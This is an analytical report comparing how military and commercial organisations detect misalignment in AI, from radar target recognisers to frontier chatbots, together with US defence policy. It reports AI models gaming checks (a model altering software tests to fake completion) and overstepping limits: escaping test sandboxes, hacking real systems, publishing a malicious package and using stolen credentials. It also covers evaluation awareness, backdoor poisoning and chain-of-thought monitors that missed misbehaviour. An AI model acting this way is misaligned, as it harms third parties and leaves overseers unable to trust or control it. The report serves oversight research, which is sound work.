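# Catching misalignment in military AI compared with commercial AI

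## Misalignment, unreliability and the kinds of military AI

An AI system is misaligned when it has learned to pursue an objective other than the one its developers or users intended. This matters to armed forces because they increasingly rely on neural networks, whose behaviour nobody writes down in advance. Conventional software follows explicit rules, and defence engineers became reasonably good at tracing and checking those rules after accidents such as the Patriot missile failures of 1991 and 2003. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why this kind of check does not work on neural networks. Developers train a network by adjusting its numerical parameters, up to trillions of them, until it performs well on examples. Nobody can tell from the parameters what the network has learned to do, so it may have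 learned the wrong thing even if it passes every test its developers thought of.

Whether military or commercial organisations are more likely to notice misalignment depends a good deal on what counts as misalignment and on who trains, runs and changes the system.

### Three faults in a target recogniser

Researchers have long used MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, to test programs that label vehicles in such images. The US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the collection in the late 1990s. Modern neural networks score about 99% on it.

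One recogniser might simply be inaccurate. It attends to the vehicle, as its builders meant it to, but confuses similar vehicles when the image is poor or the viewing angle unfamiliar. This is unreliability: the system pursues the right objective and fails at it some of the time. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how quickly accuracy falls away with angle, using a newer set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Networks that had trained at a single downward angle scored 83 to 89% at that angle, about 58% at an angle 15 degrees away and 26% at 45 degrees away. (An accuracy figure alone does not reveal the cause of such a fall, which is part of the difficulty.)

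Another recogniser might have been sabotaged. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes an experiment on eight of the MSTAR vehicle classes. The researchers added a different pattern of background noise to the training images for each class and left the vehicles themselves unchanged. The classifier scored 99.86% on test images with the same tampering and 82.18% on clean ones. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by putting a small trigger in some of the training images, so that the trigger later causes a wrong answer. It is unclear how easily an enemy could do any of this. *AutoDetect* (2025), which deals with military object detectors, describes it as unrealistic that an attacker could slip imperceptible noise into well-guarded military data. It describes attacks with adversarial patches, which are patterns that mislead a detector when they appear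 in an image, as more workable.

A recogniser can also learn the wrong cue without an enemy's involvement, as experiments on MSTAR show. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left only a narrow frame of ground, then trained and tested a network on what remained. It still identified the vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that saw only the central part of the image, including the vehicle, reached 98.5%, so the vehicle carries enough information for a high score. Networks trained on whole images nevertheless rely on the ground as well. In earlier work that Shaya reviews, removing the ground cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as large a drop as masking the vehicle caused.

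Accuracy falls when the scenery changes. On the civilian vehicles, a network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8% on further images from those places and 22.8% on images from a factory, a town and woodland. Hiding the background raised the second score to 30.8%, so the background was misleading the network in new places, but most of the loss had some other source. Real systems are likely to combine the two faults, reliance on a wrong cue and plain unreliability, and an investigator has to distinguish them.

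Because anyone can rerun the radar results, they are a better example than the popular story of an army's neural network that learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead of finding tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects the story's many versions, concludes that the incident probably never happened.

The poisoned recogniser and the one with the wrong cue behave much alike, since both use the background to identify the vehicle. The faults have different origins, so an investigator should look for an intruder in the first case and a habit of data collection in the second. CNAS likewise distinguishes misalignment from compromise by an adversary, while noting that many of the same tools detect both. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), a memorandum from the evaluation company Apollo Research, counts deliberate poisoning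 as a form of misalignment, but here the word covers only objectives that arise without sabotage.

Misalignment needs to be distinguished from unreliability because making a system more capable, the usual remedy for unreliability, may not correct a wrong objective. In CNAS's example, a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things may only get better at finding them. Shaya's results offer modest support. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better on the standard MSTAR test than one pretrained on ordinary photographs, but it was about six points more accurate when only the ground was visible, a difference that the standard scores did not show.

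Not everyone would call the radar recogniser misaligned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), limits the term to cases where a system "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent, and classes harm the system did not foresee as a mistake. Its definition of "knowingly" is so broad that even an instinctive bias can qualify, but it probably still excludes a vehicle classifier. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, defines misalignment more loosely, as behaviour that diverges from what developers or users intended, and treats accidental falsehoods as failures of reliability. The broader usage suits a comparison of both simple recognisers and chatbots, as long as a recogniser's "objective" is understood as the rule that training instilled, not a conscious aim.

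### How training produces the wrong objective

Wrong objectives arise in two main ways. The first is reward hacking, in which the system scores well on the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that came closer to the task. Software used their choices to infer a reward, a numerical score for good behaviour, and the robot trained to maximise it. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to the evaluators to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

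Reward hacking still occurs in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Since late 2024, a growing share of their progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. CNAS argues that this increases the pressure to find loopholes, and reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered software tests to make it look as though it had completed a coding task, even after being told not to.

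The other route is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but training never requires the system to distinguish the intended objective from something that merely coincides with it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the character usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. When they made the end wall permeable, the character ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

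Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for telling goal misgeneralisation apart from incompetence. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system earns little of the intended reward in new conditions because it acts capably, but as if to maximise some other reward. The test compares how likely a goal-seeking agent would be to take the path the system took, averaged over the goals it might have, with how likely a mechanism without a goal would be to take it. If the first probability is larger and the intended reward is low, the system is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, the method put the probability of goal-seeking at 0.9999 for a program that went to where the goal used to be, and at about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable for large systems. Target recognisers usually learn from labelled examples,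 a method called supervised learning, in which the researchers warn that goals and capabilities are hard to separate.

Varying the training levels does much to prevent the fault. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that a program trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But someone has to suspect that the coin's position matters before varying it.

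A system that hacks its reward scores well, so anyone who watches only the score will miss the fault. Testers can expose a misgeneralised goal by creating conditions in which pursuing it no longer achieves the intended goal, because the system will then score badly.

### Aligned with whose intentions

The developer of a commercial model and the military that uses it may want different things. Pistillo and Stix point out that a model can follow its developer's published rules faithfully and still conflict with the aims of the government agency that deploys it. For example, the rules might tell the model to safeguard privacy, while an intelligence agency asks it to help collect information on people. Refusing would be correct by the developer's standard and a fault by the agency's, and complying would be the reverse. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense arose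 partly from this kind of disagreement.

Calling a military model "aligned" is therefore not very informative without specifying whom it is aligned with. A tester applying the developer's rules will pass behaviour that a tester applying a commander's orders would report, and both would be doing their jobs properly. In simpler cases, a model does something that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as inventing a source in a logistics report. Both then have the same reason to find the fault, but they may not have the same chance of finding it.

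### Who trains, hosts and updates military AI

Engineers design and train purpose-built military AI for one military task, such as recognising targets or steering a drone. MSTAR-type radar recognisers belong in this category, although those described above are research models, not fielded weapons. An adapted commercial model is a company's general-purpose model that the company fine-tunes (trains further on new material), configures or hosts separately for military use. An ordinary commercial product is the version any customer gets. The table shows the usual division of labour, but individual contracts may differ.

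| | Who trains it | Who hosts it | Who updates it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built military AI | A defence contractor or military laboratory | The armed forces, often on the vehicle or weapon itself | The contractor or laboratory | A radar target recogniser |
| Adapted commercial model | A commercial developer, sometimes with extra training on military data | A government-authorised cloud | The developer supplies new versions and the military customer admits them | ChatGPT Mil |
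| Ordinary commercial product | A commercial developer | The developer or its cloud provider | The developer, on its own schedule | The public version of ChatGPT |

The adapted models have spread fast. In December 2025 the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, opened the GenAI.mil platform to all its service members, civilian staff and contractors. The platform began with Google's Gemini, and the defence secretary told staff to work it into their daily routine at once (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). It passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the number at almost 1.7 million by July 2026. OpenAI's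 ChatGPT and the Grok model joined at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

ChatGPT Mil is an example of a commercial model adapted for military use. The Department of War has accredited it at Impact Level 5, a security grade for sensitive but unclassified data, and lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among its uses. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that officials on both sides said they did not want the platform's models used in combat. A defence official explained that sensitive data cannot go onto a commercial model, so the military version runs in its own environment. A former official said that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds such an environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. OpenAI's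 *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) adds that data from the platform stays inside the government environment and is not used to train the company's public or commercial models.

By these descriptions, ChatGPT Mil is military mostly in its setting, that is, its cloud, accreditation, users and data. The underlying model learned its objectives mostly at OpenAI. Other projects change the model as well as the setting. In mid-2025 the Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototypes that, according to Pistillo and Stix, include models fine-tuned on the Department's own data for classified work. Fine-tuning can introduce faults as well as skills. One such fault is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broad misbehaviour. "Military-developed" AI thus ranges from a recogniser trained from scratch on military images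 to a familiar chatbot on a government server, and a model may have learned a wrong objective long before any soldier or defence official saw it.

### Five conditions for detection

This report compares military and commercial practice using its own checklist. People are likely to catch and correct a wrong objective if someone has a motive to look for it, that person has access to the system and its training history, the tests resemble real use, failures reach people who can learn from them, and someone has the authority to stop or repair the system.

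Developers do not always have a strong motive to look for faults in their systems. Researchers showed as early as 2004 that recognisers could score well on MSTAR by exploiting the ground around the vehicles, and MSTAR has remained the main benchmark since. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) observes that this problem is normally hidden because the backgrounds in MSTAR's training and test images match. A developer whose system scores 99% has little reason to look for it. Commercial developers have conflicting incentives. CNAS notes that poor alignment could limit what their products can be used for, but also that competition for market share makes it hard to spare staff and computing power for problems that have not yet hurt anyone.

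Someone who wants to look for problems also needs access. Shaya had the images and could retrain the networks, but a buyer who receives only a sealed program and a test report has no such access. The training history matters as well as the finished system. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and, as CNAS recounts, these models passed standard safety evaluations and kept the hidden behaviour through further safety training. An evaluator who saw only the models' answers would have had no warning, but the training records would have revealed the hidden behaviour.

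The coin and radar image examples both show why tests have to resemble real use. Each system did well as long as the test contained the same coincidences as its training. Realistic tests are especially hard to design for war, because an enemy has a strong incentive to create situations that the tests didn't cover.

Some faults will get past any test and appear only in use. A crew may see a recogniser label a farm shed as a tank, a mistake that the test range could not reveal, but the next version will improve only if the crew's report reaches whoever trains it. Data on GenAI.mil is kept separate to protect it, and OpenAI does not train its commercial models on what users type there, so the company's researchers may never learn of a fault on the platform unless someone reports it.

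Finally, a diagnosis is of little use to people who cannot act on it. OpenAI's researchers could correct their robot because they controlled both its training and its surroundings. With ChatGPT Mil, that control is split. The Department depends on OpenAI to retrain the model, but the Department decides whether to take a faulty version off its platform in the meantime. The armed forces may hold both powers over a purpose-built recogniser, if they also have the training data and the right to use it.

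## How commercial developers look for misalignment

Commercial developers that train and host their own models are well placed to catch a wrong objective, because they don't face the split in control that complicates ChatGPT Mil. Their staff can examine the training, monitor the model in use, take it offline and retrain it. By late 2026, the leading developers had several ways of looking for wrong objectives and had begun to let outsiders look too.

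### From training to release

Commercial developers begin checking for misalignment during training. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught these habits and resumed from an earlier saved version, or checkpoint. This repair required both the training records and the checkpoint.

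The next check comes before the company's staff start widely using a model as an agent that carries out tasks by itself. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced for this stage.

Before release, developers also place models in simulated high-stakes situations to see whether they deceive or cheat. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran such tests on each other's models. Anthropic's reason, quoted in VentureBeat, was that no single team can think of every scenario worth trying. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend).

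Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a technical report on a new model. Both the cards and the separate risk reports include unfavorable findings. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned release so far, but reported that it sometimes took "concerning actions" to get around obstacles. OpenAI added caveats to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, explaining which alignment tests it had built after training the model and cautioning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

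Monitoring matters more once a model is on sale. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and can block content such as malware in real time. They are mainly meant to stop customers from misusing the model, but they can also stop a model that misbehaves unprompted. Outsiders report some faults directly. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

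### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo cites the example of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders would normally have tested the model.

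In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

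Two METR reports from November 2026 give an idea of how much outsiders can learn this way. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both, not just information in the preset categories. METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

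METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to disclose this and to describe the gaps in general terms. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the missing material could speed up other developers and that the committee could not have it. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Neither report is mainly about misalignment, but a report on an AI system with the wrong objective could easily depend on the same kind of confidential detail.

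OpenAI divided the work among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November 2026). Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will look for this in training, tests and internal use, and will study whether the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly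 to OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

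### How Anthropic found four break-ins

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the first results. In about 141,000 test runs, the company identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment had left the connection open.

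In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that machine to get into the company's database. In its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

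The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, yet nobody had noticed any of them. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but mostly it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had since rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It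 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely to identify a real system.

The company concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and had pursued the flag recklessly. That behaviour is misalignment by the developer's standard. The change of diagnosis matters because closing an internet connection fixes an operational failure but doesn't change the model's behaviour.

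Anthropic discovered a fourth incident partly because of the outside review. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a batch that the first search had missed, including one of a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious. It has published the PyPI transcript, so other researchers can check that part of the analysis.

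The investigation exposed weaknesses in detection methods as well as in the models. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. None of them had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no legitimate solution. When the company ran its new monitors over the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A set of monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified the behaviour as harmless, based on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

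Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the incidents, but it suspects that flawed tasks left in its normal training contributed. In an experiment described in its August post, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward more than Anthropic's production models did.

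### When a model recognises the test

In these incidents, models mistook the real world for a test. Evaluation awareness usually raises the opposite concern, that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often realised it was being tested, and that its system card described far greater "situational awareness" than in earlier models. A year later, according to Forkast, Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length. The true share could be higher, since models do not always write down everything that influences them. These findings come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend, but they suggest that the problem is not rare.

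Good test results can be ambiguous. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that ship with the product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem, but the company designed the test around a fault it already knew about, and a model that recognised the test could also score zero.

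Bad results can be ambiguous too. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies about real-world behavior.

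Developers can avoid the problem of models recognising tests by examining what they have done in real work. Apollo and METR can do some of this at OpenAI, because their access includes records from internal use or training. The chain of thought may become less helpful, though. Forkast reports that Astra's reasoning is more opaque than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although monitors that see only the model's actions do better with Astra than with the older model.

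### What depends on the developer's choice

Of the five conditions for detection, the two that commercial developers come closest to meeting are access, at least for their own staff, and authority to stop or repair a system. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble. In April of that year, it had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks, and readmitted those only after repairs.

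Their motive to look for misalignment is less dependable. Anthropic needed the April freeze because it was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. Some human reviewers had also dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use. Competition can also shorten outside testing. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR complained in 2025 that it had little time with OpenAI's o3, though it still found that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Anthropic says that a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that preventing a race requires companies and governments to coordinate in ways outsiders can verify.

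Few outsiders see the most capable internal models, and many of those few work for METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR now has roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR, which is hard to answer because METR can publish warnings but cannot order anyone to act on them. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Anthropic defends keeping some information secret because it would help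 malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and says that evaluators with deep access can give the public reasoned conclusions without releasing it.

Commercial developers seem to learn from one another's failures largely because they choose to publish them. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real systems since January, but its staff went looking only after OpenAI publicly described a similar failure, the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had not disclosed it, the four break-ins by Anthropic's models might have gone unnoticed in the transcripts for much longer.

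## What US defence policy asks of an AI system's behaviour

A commercial developer largely decides for itself what counts as misbehaviour in its models. Military programme offices have less freedom, because presidents, defence secretaries and Congress have written down how military AI should behave. This could help with detection, since officials who must show that a system meets a standard have a reason to look for faults. But that reason applies only to faults the standard covers, and the main policy documents describe good behaviour without mentioning misalignment by name.

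Consider an invented example based on the MSTAR experiments. A contractor trains a radar recogniser on images of tanks parked on gravel and trucks parked on grass, and the recogniser learns to tell gravel from grass. Every trial takes place on the same range with the vehicles in their usual places, so the recogniser passes them all because its wrong objective gives the right output there.

### "Reliable" and "governable" in the 2020 principles

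In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which military systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The reliability principle requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and their safety, security and effectiveness to be subject to "testing and assurance within those defined uses across their entire life-cycles".

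The gravel recogniser satisfies this principle, because it has a defined use and worked when testers tried it within that use. The principle also covers the system's whole life cycle, so testing has to continue after the system enters service, when the scenery may change. This offers some protection, but later tests on the same range will give the same result.

The "governable" principle is more demanding. Engineers must design systems to "fulfill their intended functions" while having the ability "to detect and avoid unintended consequences", and it must be possible to "disengage or deactivate" systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". The recogniser has an off switch, so it meets the deactivation requirement. It probably fails the detection requirement, because neither the recogniser nor its operators can detect that its labels depend on the gravel. The trials would not reveal this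 failure, and the off switch is of little use until the system has visibly gone wrong, which for a weapon might be after it has fired at a truck.

The "traceable" principle may do more to expose the fault than either of these. It calls for auditable data sources and design procedures, and an auditor who looked through the training images might notice that every tank stood on gravel.

### Four definitions in NSPM-11

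President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It requires national security agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each property.

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | Does the gravel recogniser have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Yes, while conditions match those of the trials |
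| Robustness | The ability to keep up "a level of performance" as circumstances vary, even in conditions the system was not meant for | No, but only a trial that changes the ground will reveal this |
| Steerability | The ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives" | Apparently not, since it learned a different objective, but its outputs give no sign of this |
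| Controllability | The ability to watch how a system runs and what results from it, and to "take corrective action as needed" | On paper, yes, but its monitors see only correct labels |

The memorandum does not use the word "alignment", but steerability comes close to it. The other three definitions mostly concern results, whereas this one concerns internal behaviour and objectives. An official who took it seriously would have to find out what the recogniser had learned as well as how it scored. However, the definition describes an ability to shape the system, so a contractor who is able to retrain the recogniser could meet it without knowing that the recogniser needs retraining. The memorandum also gives no way to measure steerability. Shaya's test of blanking out the vehicle would be a good start for a recogniser, but there is no comparably simple test for a frontier model.

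The definition does not specify who sets the objectives. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, takes "steerable" to mean steerable to the commander's intent. The rest of the memorandum supports this reading, since it stresses the chain of command and forbids vendors to materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. On this reading, a model that refuses a lawful order is faulty, even if it is following its developer's rules.

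Robustness is the property most likely to expose the gravel recogniser in practice, but testers can't tell from a failed robustness test whether the system has the wrong objective or is unreliable. The result also depends on what they measure. Langosco and colleagues' game-playing program still dodged obstacles skilfully after they moved the coin, so a tester who scored only its running and jumping would have recorded a steady "level of performance".

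The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" has a similar gap. It covers detecting and recovering from "performance degradation", data loss and data spillage in AI systems, but a system that capably pursues the wrong objective can do serious harm without any degradation. Claude Mythos 5, for example, was not performing badly when it broke into a security company's database during a test. The importance of this gap is hard to judge because the term does not appear in any of the tasks in the published text.

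Commentators disagree about how much of NSPM-11 is new. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares it with the Trump administration's own earlier directives and sees a turn towards caution. He attributes this partly to evidence of AI models getting around limits set by programmers. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, compares it with the Biden memorandum it replaced and sees more continuity than change. He also doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of accountability.

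Nguyen points out that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. The memorandum tells agencies to prioritise research on all four properties and calls for a plan for new computing facilities that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Under the memorandum, the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn whether they include a test of steerability.

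### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

Weapons are subject to more specific rules under Directive 3000.09, which the Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

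Most autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before they enter service. For the first approval, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review the design and the test plans. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the reviewers consider the test results. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks.

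The testing requirements also apply to the exempt weapons. Tests must show that a weapon will function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must stop the attack or request further instructions from its operator.

The gravel recogniser would be less likely to meet these requirements than NSPM-11's definition of reliability. An adaptive enemy might well move its tanks off the gravel, and a trial that imitated this move would expose the fault. But testers have to choose which countermeasures to imitate, and they may try camouflage and jamming long before they think of changing the ground. The rule about breaking off an attack helps less, because nothing alerts the system when it mistakes a truck for a tank.

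The directive also leaves out much of the AI that armed forces now use. If a person approves each target, the weapon that carries the recogniser is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military hacking agent built on a model like Mythos 5. It also does not apply to a chatbot that helps staff write plans.

NSPM-11 ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and be consistent with the memorandum's wider policy, including the four properties. Horowitz wrote in June that an update was already expected and made sense given the pace of technological change, though nobody yet knew what it would contain. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's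 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed only an update, even though people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant.

It is unclear whether the Department has issued the new version. Whether that version requires steerability matters for detecting misalignment. If it does, reviewers will have grounds to ask what objective a weapon has learned, as well as whether it worked in trials.

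### What Congress added

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, deals with AI models more generally. Section 1533 requires a team drawn from across the Department to assess and oversee them. The head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is in charge of the Department's adoption of AI, leads the team. The team's main task is to produce a standard framework for assessing models by June 2027. By then the Department's staff will have been using Gemini on GenAI.mil for about a year and a half, and ChatGPT and Grok for most of a year.

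Section 1535 sets up a steering committee on the future of AI, which must consider how the Department should adopt and oversee much more capable systems, including artificial general intelligence. Section 6603 covers how the intelligence agencies develop and use AI.

A common framework could help considerably in detecting misalignment if it required developers to show what their models had learned. It would help much less if it only standardised performance measurements, because a model can perform very well, as the gravel recogniser does, without having learned what its developers intended.

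### Turning the principles into tests for misalignment

In October 2025, before NSPM-11, Apollo researchers Pistillo and Stix proposed a way to make "reliable" and "governable" more precise. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the Department and several other agencies to refine their AI assurance frameworks, and Pistillo and Stix wanted the new guidance to include tests for misalignment.

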